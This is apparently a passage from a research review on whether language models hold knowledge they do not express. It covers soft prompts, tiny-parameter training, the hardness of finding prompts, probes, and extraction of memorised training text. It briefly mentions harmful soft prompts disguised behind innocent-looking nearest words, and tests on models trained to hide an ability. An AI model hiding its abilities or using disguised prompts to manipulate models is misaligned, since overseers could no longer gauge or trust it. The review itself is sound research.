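A large set of problems can also add very little if training changes only a handful of numbers, as in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this approach to mathematics with a very small version of the low-rank update. They split each weight matrix W into its strongest directions, written UΣVᵀ, and train a few numbers v₁, v₂ and so on that control fixed random combinations of them:

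$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

The matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed. If all the layers share the same numbers, the whole update can consist of 13 numbers, or 208 bits at 16 bits each.

Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. The size of the gain is uncertain because they give the untrained score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, and they also list 76.0% for a smaller model. Harder tests are more informative, so the table shows the results of training on difficult problems.

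| Numbers trained | AIME 2024 | Average of six mathematics tests | Share of the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 40.3% | 0% |
| 13 | 16.0% | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 16.7% | 53.2% | 87% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 20.0% | 55.2% | 100% |

Two thirds of the gain fits into 26 bytes, which is much stronger evidence than any soft prompt's score that the training elicited existing knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by giving longer answers.

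Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make it a particularly easy case. All the tests were in mathematics, and the researchers don't claim that the results extend to other subjects.

The type of training also mattered. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions gave 83% on GSM8K, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues argue that this is because a reward indicates only whether an answer was right, whereas a written solution is full of incidental wording that the model must also learn to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained their soft prompts on written solutions, so by this reasoning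 some of their 256 vectors were used to reproduce the teacher's wording, and the ability itself may have needed far fewer.

Switching off parts of a model can be an even smaller intervention than adding to it. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) switched off up to three attention heads, which raised SmolLM3's arithmetic score from 70.4% to 83.5% on problems not used to choose the heads. Choosing three heads, even from 1,000, conveys only about 27 bits of information, so the model must already have had the ability, and some heads must have been interfering with it. Most gains were more modest, with the other 11 combinations of model and task improving by 1.3 to 6.3 points.

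Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used no labelled examples. They computed the difference between the internal vectors of Qwen3-4B before and after its further training. They then converted this difference to fit Qwen3-14B and added it to the vectors of the version that had not been further trained. That model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by the further-trained Qwen3-14B. Because the difference came from a smaller model, it is unlikely to have supplied mathematics that the larger one lacked.

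### Do soft prompts work with few examples?

These results don't show that a soft prompt can learn from a handful of examples. Ye and colleagues changed all the weights, as did Wang and colleagues. Morris and colleagues trained very few parameters, but on thousands of problems. In the soft-prompt studies with clear gains, the tuning sets ranged from 800 to nearly 29,000 examples.

| Soft-prompt study | Tuning set for one prompt | Gain |
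|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fixing software with a 7B model | Probably about 300 tasks | 2.2 points |
| Zhong and colleagues, facts in BERT | 800 facts | 17.5 points over handwritten prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues, four subjects | Up to 12,800 answers | 15.0 points on average |
| Yuan and colleagues, order of steps in PaLM | About 24,000 pairs | 24.8 points over always answering "no" |
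| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics with GPT-OSS | 28,946 answers | 13.1 points |

The size in the first row is a guess based on the names of the two datasets, SkyRL-v0-80 and SkyRL-v0-220. The gain of 2.2 points on 500 tasks is not much larger than chance variation could produce, and the teacher had gained only 1.4 points, so this result is a poor test of whether small tuning sets work. The other studies in the table don't answer the question either, because they used a lot of data and did not determine how little would be enough.

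Soft prompts need many training steps, but those steps can reuse the same few examples. Kuratov and colleagues trained each vector on a single text. Training on few examples is difficult because a 256-vector prompt has ample room to memorise them. The two-vector prompt that recovered half of the GPT-OSS teacher's gain has much less room.

However, a model can keep improving on other problems after memorising its training examples. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on one problem, it solved that problem nearly every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. Training a two-vector prompt on one problem, with the model frozen, would combine the strictest limits from these studies. If this produced a large gain, it would be very hard to attribute that gain to the tuning set.

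For temporal dependency, the corresponding experiment would use ten or a hundred of TaskLAMA's pairs, and the results might well differ from those in mathematics. Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics with worked solutions, so one problem could be enough to elicit a familiar way of working. PaLM's pretraining probably included many lists of instructions but few texts that state which steps could be swapped.

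## Why do written prompts fail where a learned one succeeds?

A frozen model receives both written and soft prompts as a sequence of vectors and processes them with the same weights. The limits on attention that Petrov and colleagues derived apply to both. Yet a few trained vectors often succeed at tasks where no written instruction has. One possible reason is that no text can put the model into the state the task needs. Another is that such text exists but nobody has found it. The trained vectors may also carry information from the tuning set that a short instruction leaves out.

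| Reason | What it predicts | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No text produces the needed state | Better wording, longer prompts and automatic search all fall short | Could be the model or the tuning set |
| A suitable text exists but is hard to find | A wider search closes the gap, perhaps with a short text | Mostly the model |
| The vectors carry information from the tuning set | A long text with the same information closes the gap, and a short one doesn't | At least partly the tuning set |

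More than one of these explanations can apply to the same soft prompt. With BERT, a better-worded sentence achieved most of the gain on countries, while much of the gain on continents came from learning the most common answer.

### Searching for the right words

A 20-token instruction drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and people usually try only a handful. Soft-prompt training is an easier search because it adjusts vectors, which, unlike words, can change in small steps.

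Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that finding a good written prompt can be hard in a precise sense. Take a frozen transformer F and a task S, which is a set of questions with their answers. Fix a permitted loss α and a maximum length for the prompt P. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of tokens meets both conditions:

$$\mathcal{L}(F,\,P\oplus S)\le\alpha,\qquad \operatorname{len}(P)\le c\,\operatorname{len}(S_a)^d$$

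P ⊕ S means putting the same prompt before every question, len(S_a) is the length of the longest answer, and c and d are positive constants. The main theorem is that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly by running the model, but no known method always finds a suitable prompt, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once. For any such set, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task for which a suitable prompt exists exactly when the conditions can all hold. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The theorem holds even for a task with one question and one answer.

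This result means that a failed search for a good text prompt is weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't show that a good prompt for PaLM is hard to find, because it concerns the worst case and uses transformers built for the proof.

Searching for the best prompt is difficult even in small cases. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied networks that predict sequences of two symbols. Even by trying every possible prompt, they could not reliably identify the best one. The best prompts often made sense only to someone who knew the training data, and genuine examples of the task could be surprisingly poor prompts. Suppose, for example, that the task is to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and the prompt is six flips of that coin. About a third of the time, those flips include two or more heads, and an ideal predictor that starts with every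 bias equally likely then puts the chance of heads at 37.5% or higher.

In the coin experiments by Genewein and colleagues, six learned prompt vectors beat every written prompt of six flips, but a much longer written prompt could match them. A longer prompt can make the prediction less sensitive to the next flip. After one head in eight flips, an ideal predictor's estimate for heads is exactly 20%, and one more head would raise it to 27%. After 19 heads in 98 flips, the estimate is also 20%, but one more head would raise it only to 21%.

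A learned vector can hold far more information than a written token. Kuratov and colleagues stored about 4,900 bits in one vector for Llama 3.1 8B. That model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17 bits, and a written prompt would need nearly 300 tokens to convey as much.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any model and question, there are some long answers that no short prompt can produce, because there are fewer short prompts than long answers. A very long prompt can outweigh the question, so that the model gives almost the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible combination of answers from prompts of the permitted length. But these proofs concern arbitrary answers. The answers to an everyday task follow patterns that a short rule may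 describe, so the proofs don't show that no written prompt would work for such a task.

The gap on TaskLAMA could have any of the three causes, since Yuan and colleagues tried only two written prompts. A better test would be to write out the rules that the annotators learned in training, then automatically try many wordings and score them on the training tasks. If a 20-token text reached 79% on the test tasks, that would be strong evidence of latent knowledge, because such a text can carry at most 332 bits from the roughly 24,000 training answers. If PaLM came close to that score only with hundreds of training pairs in its prompt, the pairs probably supplied much of the gain.

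### What one mathematics prompt learned

Zhang and colleagues, whose soft prompts recovered most of the gains of reinforcement learning, examined one of these prompts in detail. Its 256 vectors make GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B, the student, solve mathematics problems more like its teacher. The teacher, the student and the prompted student each answered 100 competition problems twice, which gave 600 solutions. Each model then read the same solutions, and at every token Zhang and colleagues compared its probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

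$$D(T\,\|\,A)=\sum_{w}p_T(w)\,\log\frac{p_T(w)}{p_A(w)},\qquad G=1-\frac{D(T\,\|\,A)}{D(T\,\|\,S)}$$

Here w runs over the possible next tokens, T is the teacher, S is the plain student and A is the student with some addition to its input. G is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the addition closes, with D averaged over all positions. The table gives the results on the teacher's own solutions.

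| Addition to the student's input | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| The same prompt after 40 training steps | 78% |
| The same prompt before training | 2% |
| Instruction to question and check each intermediate result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction, also asking for a second method | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read the problem carefully | 1.1% |
| Higher setting for reasoning effort | 0.0% |

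The trained prompt made the student more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". The student had tended to state a result and move on, but with the trained prompt it stopped to check the result, as the teacher does. The checking instruction called for this same behaviour, yet it closed only one percentage point more of the gap than the neutral instruction.

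Zhang and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message anyone could put into words. They tried three instructions in one setting, without searching for better wordings or showing the student any of the teacher's solutions. Their measure also favours the soft prompt, because it tracks the student's divergence from the teacher, including differences in phrasing, and training on the teacher's solutions reduces almost exactly that. An instruction might make the student check its work in different words from the teacher's, and perhaps get more answers right, without moving it much closer to the teacher by this measure. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy for the written instructions, and their whole analysis uses one soft prompt.

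Length can't be the main obstacle for written instructions. The ones tested were much shorter than 256 vectors, but a soft prompt of two vectors recovered half of the teacher's gain in accuracy on the same student.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affects the answer directly, through answer tokens attending to it, or indirectly, through question tokens that attend to it first. When only answer tokens could attend to the prompt, 80% of its improvement remained. When only question tokens could, 33% remained, and when no tokens could, about 1% did. The two routes overlap, since 80% and 33% add up to more than 100%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the student attending to the prompt as it generates the answer, and less comes from changes in how it processes the question. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on the soft prompt, so a written instruction may work the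 same way.

In another experiment, only answer tokens could attend to the prompt, and the researchers replaced what each one received from it at layer 5 with the average across all answer tokens. The share of the prompt's improvement that remained fell from 80% to 28%. Different answer tokens evidently receive different information from the prompt, so it seems to work more like a set of cues for particular moments than a single standing instruction. Thousands of the teacher's solutions could show when to check a result, which simply advising the student to check does not. This is consistent with the vectors carrying information from the tuning set. But the student may already have been able to recognise those moments, and the vectors may only have made it act on them.

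### Why the nearest words reveal so little

An obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest to it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on soft prompts for six models and found that between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still closest to the word they had started from. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that word. Their cosine similarity to it was typically 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly unrelated (in 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is usually within about 0.03 of zero), so a vector with a cosine of 0.3 to its starting word can still be far closer to that word than to any other.

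The mathematics prompt was the exception. Its vectors barely changed direction during training (cosine 0.999), yet its effect rose from 2% to 86.8% of the gap. Either very small changes in direction have a large effect, or training mainly changed the vectors' lengths. In both cases, the words nearest the vectors reflect where training began and reveal almost nothing about what it added.

It is even possible to choose the words in advance. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They added a penalty to the usual loss ℓ that kept the prompt P close to the embeddings E(t) of a chosen text t with m tokens:

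$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(t)\rVert^2}{m}$$

The 62 target texts were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. With the penalty's weight, γ, set to 0.01, the words nearest to the trained prompt reproduced the target text almost perfectly for four of the tasks and fairly well for the fifth. Accuracy was on average 0.6% to 2.3% below that of soft prompts trained without the penalty. One prompt that sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, used to rate film reviews, read as a line of computer code.

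Soft prompts constrained to stay near a true description of the task did no better than those constrained to stay near irrelevant text. The constraint reduced accuracy less in larger models. Khashabi and colleagues explain that each word has a region of vectors around it, and that the model's many layers can respond very differently to vectors within the same region. They also warn that someone could distribute a harmful soft prompt whose nearest words look innocent.

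A soft prompt whose nearest words are meaningless may still do something that a simple instruction could describe, but finding that instruction requires a better method than looking up the nearest words.

### Translating soft prompts into text

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model describe the soft prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, takes the internal vectors that the soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them at another layer while the model processes a request for a description. The results depend heavily on which two layers the researcher chooses.

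In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tuned a soft prompt of 20 vectors on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B for each of 635 language tasks, such as summarising, translating and judging whether an explanation is plausible. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model to translate a soft prompt into written instructions for its task. They trained this translator on 539 of the tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and tested it on the other 96.

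Kongsomjit and colleagues tested whether the translations were more than plausible guesses by using them as written prompts. They sampled ten translations for each soft prompt, kept the one that did best on the task's training examples, and scored it on new examples using ROUGE-L, which compares the words of an answer, in order, with those of the correct answer. The translations averaged 0.22 and the soft prompts about 0.7, so the translations kept roughly 32% of the original performance. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13%. About 84% of the translations did at least as well as a generic prompt that only asked for the best prediction of the output.

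Most of the loss in translating a soft prompt into words comes from replacing it with any ordinary description of the task. Even the true task descriptions did hardly better than the translations. They scored only 0.24 on the training tasks, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat them on the 96 test tasks. The results therefore don't show that translation loses two thirds of a soft prompt's content.

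Answer format probably explains part of this gap. If the correct answer is the single word "plausible" and the model gives it in a ten-word sentence, the response is right but its ROUGE-L score is only about 0.18. Tuning on 450 examples teaches the model to give just the word. A written prompt with a few worked examples might do the same, and adding one to the comparison would show how much of the gap remains.

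Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator describes what a task is but not how to solve it, because none of its training texts explained how. Its descriptions can also be fluent but wrong. For example, it described a soft prompt for rating film reviews from terrible to great as one for sorting messages into invitations, requests to share and information.

A second translator gives more direct evidence that soft prompts carry information from the tuning set. Kongsomjit and colleagues generated 5,500 small datasets, each with sentences to sort under five related labels, and trained this translator to list a dataset's labels from its soft prompt. Given soft prompts for new datasets, it named 80% of the correct labels. For a prompt about instruments, it listed the five correct labels, piano, violin, guitar, flute and drum, but also added harp, cello and banjo. The frozen model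 already knew these words, but the information about which five belonged to this task could only have come from the tuning set. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses once the translator has identified the topic. A list of five labels is also short enough to write into an instruction, so this result doesn't by itself show that a soft prompt contains information that words can't express.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of image-recognition models, proposes a control for such translations. The model describes the objects in the training images once with the soft prompt and once without it. Each set of descriptions then becomes a written instruction for the model without the soft prompt. Any difference in score between the two instructions shows what the soft prompt added to the text.

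The blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) covers cases where a suitable written prompt was known to exist. It describes four-vector soft prompts trained to make Gemma 3 4B behave as it does when told "Be concise" or told to answer in Spanish. The concise prompt closed 97% of the gap to the instructed model, but when asked what the prompt meant, Gemma gave answers such as "Rewrite." It described the Spanish prompt in Spanish without clearly naming the instruction.

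The post then trained new prompts inside short phrases such as "Be …" and "Please …", with the vectors in place of the missing words. The new concise prompt closed 99% of the gap, and Gemma now described it as "Be concise." Gemma also identified the Spanish prompt correctly, in English. The first concise prompt therefore had an exact two-word equivalent, even though the model couldn't state it. This is a small demonstration on one model and a few targets, but it suggests that failing to put a soft prompt into words, including the mathematics prompt, is weak evidence that no written prompt could do the same job.

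The post also reports an experiment whose target had no known written equivalent. Shifting Gemma's internal vectors directly made the model write in a dark, literary style, and soft prompts were trained to imitate the result. The ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the gap, and the one trained inside phrases closed 66%. Gemma described the one trained inside phrases as an instruction to emulate the novelist J. G. Ballard, but also as an instruction to speak in the voice of a character Gemma had made up. These descriptions are suggestive at best. Testing them would mean giving them to the plain model as instructions and measuring how much of the gap they close.

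### Do soft prompts depend on unnatural inputs?

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in parts of the embedding space where natural language doesn't occur. They argue that this makes comparisons with written prompts misleading and may leave models open to manipulation. The finding also raises doubt about whether a soft prompt's success shows latent knowledge, because the prompt might drive the model into behaviour that no natural input would produce. Similarly, small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier report an object that isn't there, and nobody takes this as evidence of what the classifier knows.

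The Gemma experiments address this doubt. The post measured how well a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into recognisable features, could reconstruct the vectors that each soft prompt produced. In the middle of the network, the error for the ordinary concise prompt was about 50 times that for random tokens, so this prompt put the model into an unusual state. For the prompt trained inside phrases, the error was closer to normal, yet the effect on behaviour was at least as strong. This means that, for that task, the unusual state was a by-product of the training and didn't cause the effect.

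The resemblance to ordinary text was still limited. Of the 532 features that the written instruction activated at that layer, the soft prompt trained inside phrases activated 36 and the ordinary soft prompt activated 5. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) found a trade-off between a soft prompt's readability and its performance, so some of a prompt's effect may depend on vectors that are unlike text.

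The usual reply to the objection is that the frozen weights still do all the processing, however strange the input. This reply is persuasive when a soft prompt works on new questions. An image attack can succeed by forcing one particular wrong answer, but a fixed set of vectors that raises accuracy on hundreds of unseen tasks has to make the model respond correctly to each question's content, and the vectors can't contain those questions.

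But the reply doesn't establish that training gave the model the relevant knowledge. Random weights also process whatever they receive, and the untrained transformer in the coin experiments still predicted well with a soft prompt. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts put their trained networks into internal states that ordinary coin flips don't produce, and that the networks still predicted well from those states. An unnatural input can therefore draw on what a network learned in training, but it can also get good predictions from a network that learned nothing. Experiments need controls for what the tuning set can teach, whether or not the soft prompt resembles text.

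For some purposes it doesn't matter that the input is unnatural. Nordby answers Bailey and colleagues by saying that an evaluation of hidden abilities should use every available way to influence the model. That makes sense if the people who might misuse a model have its weights, because they can train soft prompts too. But users of an online chatbot can usually send only text. If no text brings out an ability, a soft-prompt score would overstate what they could do with the model.

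## What other evidence shows that models hold knowledge they do not express?

Gains from a soft prompt are hard to interpret because the tuning set may have supplied some of the answers. This is less likely in other tests, where either the answer is too long and arbitrary to learn from other examples or there are no examples to learn from.

### Recovering memorised text

Language models can recite parts of their training data word for word. Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, tested whether a soft prompt could make a frozen model recite more. They took 15,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tuned the prompt on 14,000 of them. They then tested the prompt on the other 1,000, giving the model only the opening of each passage. They counted a passage as recovered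 if the model got all 50 tokens of the continuation right.

| Model | Trained on this collection | Opening only | Opening with soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Yes | 16.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion weights | Yes | 45.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | No | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | No | 1.9% | – |

The larger GPT-Neo averages about 3.2 bits per token on ordinary text it has not seen, so a typical 50-token continuation contains about 160 bits. A model that had not memorized the continuation would almost never predict every token correctly. A simple rule learned from the tuning set can greatly raise the score on yes-or-no questions, so recovering a passage that was not in the tuning set is much clearer evidence of storage than better classification. The soft prompt may have learned something general from its 14,000 examples, such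 as to continue text word for word, but the words themselves must have come from the model's weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) makes the same argument about books.

Some continuations are easy to predict, which may explain why GPT-2 got a few right. Ozdayi and colleagues split the passages at random, so the tuning set may have contained near-copies of some test passages. Training a soft prompt for GPT-2 on the same passages would show how much predictability and near-copies matter.

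Wang, Bao and colleagues (*Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, 2024) trained a separate network to produce a different soft prompt for each opening. With the larger GPT-Neo, this method recovered 65.1% of test passages from the same collection. The single soft prompt had evidently failed to recover some text that the model had stored.

None of this is evidence of what the model knows if the prompt was trained on the text it recovers. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found an optimised prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one that made it produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from 2026, long after the model was trained. They therefore compare results on training text with results on similar text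 that the model can't have seen. When OLMo 2 32B continued Wikipedia articles from its training data, it got 7.54% of ten-token continuations exactly right. For articles from after its training, the figure was about 1.84%, so prediction alone could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports a similar contrast for emails.

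Cooper and colleagues also found that a model had stored much text it would almost never produce. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code* when prompted with the 50 tokens before it. They compared the results with those for a newer book by the same author, after removing its quotations from older works. No stretch of the newer book had a probability above about 10⁻²¹, while stretches above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the 68.5% is latent knowledge in the form of memorized text, which the researchers found without any tuning.

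### Recall without a tuning set

Facts are a harder case, because a short answer is easier to guess than a long passage. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model can also answer four questions about it, two in each direction.

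GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11–12%. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests reasoning mostly helped the models find stored facts.

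Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If it answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. The preceding text may also let the model guess the answer. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that looked guessable, but testing the models on a matched set of facts from after their training would show how many they could still guess.

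Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models a smaller hint, the first token of the correct answer. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors. A random or incorrect first token made the answers worse.

One token can carry 17 bits, which is still enough to single out one answer among many thousands. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and had been equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. When the models reasoned without the cue, they also got most of the questions it had corrected right in at least some attempts. These two checks make the corrected errors much better evidence of stored facts.

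### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define hidden knowledge by comparing two ways of ranking possible answers. Let A be the set of correct answers to a question q, W a set of plausible wrong ones, and S a method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge according to S is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

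$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

An external method uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal method can also use the vectors inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

Their internal method was a linear probe, the simplest kind, trained to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B ranked six answers when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six,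 "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct.

| Scoring method | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| Probability of "correct" when asked to check the answer | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Linear probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external method's (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

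The probe learned from 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps with the test and chose relations whose answers are hard to guess. Halving the number of training questions barely changed the result, which suggests that the probe wasn't learning facts from them. However, a product's manufacturer can often be guessed from the product's name, as Zhong and colleagues' Naive Bayes program showed, so the gap for spouses and authors is more convincing.

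The wrong answers in the probe's training data came from very random sampling, which often produces garbled or invented names. A probe could therefore rank many correct answers highly just by scoring real names above fake ones, without connecting them to the question. Using correct answers to other questions as the wrong answers would test for this.

The definition also requires trying every external method, but the study tried only three. Of these, asking the model to check an answer always worked best. A different prompt wording might narrow the gap further. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models would express much apparently hidden knowledge if given the right context.

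Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

### Probes compared with written answers

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to the soft-prompt result on step order. They trained linear probes to read three properties of a request from a model's internal vectors before the model began to answer: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. They also described the categories to the same models, gave four labelled examples and asked for a written classification. An answer counted as correct only if all three properties were right.

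| Method | Labelled examples | Ordinary requests | Misleadingly worded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, written answer | 4 | 68.04% | – |
| Classifiers without Llama's internal vectors | 1,600 | 83.26–85.98% | 35.91–38.64% |
| Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 1,600 | 94.02% | 60.45% |

Across four models, the probes beat the written answers by 25 to 38 percentage points. But classifiers that never saw Llama's internal vectors also beat its written answers, by as much as 18 points. Most of the 26-point gap for Llama could therefore have come from the 1,600 labelled examples. The probes' lead over those classifiers is better evidence that the vectors contain the information. That lead was 8 points on ordinary requests and about 22 on misleading ones.

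Llama's written answers were almost as good as the probe at identifying whether a request would change something (98.04% against 99.24%). The gap was largest for whether a request needs outside information (78.80% against 97.28%). That label is partly a convention, since it depends on what a model can be expected to know already. The probe had 1,600 examples to learn the convention from, while the written prompt had four.

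A trained probe thus raises the same question as a trained prompt. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has about as many trained parameters as a single prompt vector. The probe is the stricter test in one respect, because it only reads what the model has already computed from the plain question, whereas a soft prompt can start a new computation. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and Choo and colleagues did not test whether these properties affect which tools a model chooses.

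### Knowledge that later tuning cannot reach

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, show that it is as easy to underestimate what a model knows as to overestimate it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The original training text contained the facts about both halves, and the models had memorised it almost perfectly.

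| Original training text for each person | Correct answers about people outside the tuning set |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, facts in varying order | 96.6% |

Changing every weight, using a larger model and training for longer all failed to solve the problem for models trained on one biography per person. Probes showed that the model had stored the employer as the next item after a particular birth date, birthplace and university, so the person's name was not enough to retrieve it. Just after the person's name, a probe could identify the employer only about as often as guessing would, but just before the employer's name it was right nearly every time. With varied biographies, the probe could identify the employer from the person's name alone.

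A soft prompt trained on the same questions would probably fail too, since full fine-tuning did. But the model could recite the facts in their original setting, so they were in its weights. A prompt that made it recite the whole biography before answering might well succeed. The failure of one elicitation method therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Researchers also test elicitation methods on models they have trained to hide a known ability.

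Models may later become able to use knowledge they do not at first express. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made eight language models memorise facts through a meaningless key token. Fine-tuning on a small set of meaningful prompts then taught the models to use those facts more generally. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that a model can store a fact and still fail to reason with it because the fact is not available in the layers that do the reasoning.

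### Which tests could apply to the order of steps?

The table ranks these kinds of evidence by how well they separate stored knowledge from learned answers, with the best at the top.

| Evidence | What else could explain a success | Use for temporal dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting long unseen passages, with newer text for comparison | Very little | Little, since reciting a recipe doesn't show which steps could be swapped |
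| Recalling facts without a tuning set | Hints in the context or the cue | Good, if the test uses the probabilities of whole texts |
| Ranking hard-to-guess answers with a probe | Patterns in the probe's training data | Limited, since "yes" and "no" are easy to guess |
| Sorting questions into categories with a probe or soft prompt | Rules learned from the labelled examples | Direct, but needs a text classifier trained on the same examples |

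Giving the model the first token of the answer would be useless on TaskLAMA's yes-or-no questions, because that token is the whole answer. A probe on PaLM's internal vectors would be easy to train on the labelled pairs, but as with the soft prompt, it would be unclear whether PaLM already held the knowledge or the training supplied it.

The most promising test would need no training. A researcher could take a written list of steps in a workable order, swap steps A and B, and measure how much less probable the model finds the result:

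$$d(A,B)=\log p(\text{list with } A \text{ before } B)-\log p(\text{list with } B \text{ before } A)$$

If the model has stored which orders are compulsory, d should usually be larger for dependent pairs than for independent ones. The researcher could adapt the method Gekhman and colleagues use to score answers, comparing dependent pairs with independent ones and reporting how often the dependent pair has the larger d. A model without the knowledge would score about 50%. The labels would be used only for scoring, so the model could not learn from them. Yuan and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the order of steps in generated lists, but not to judge the labelled pairs.

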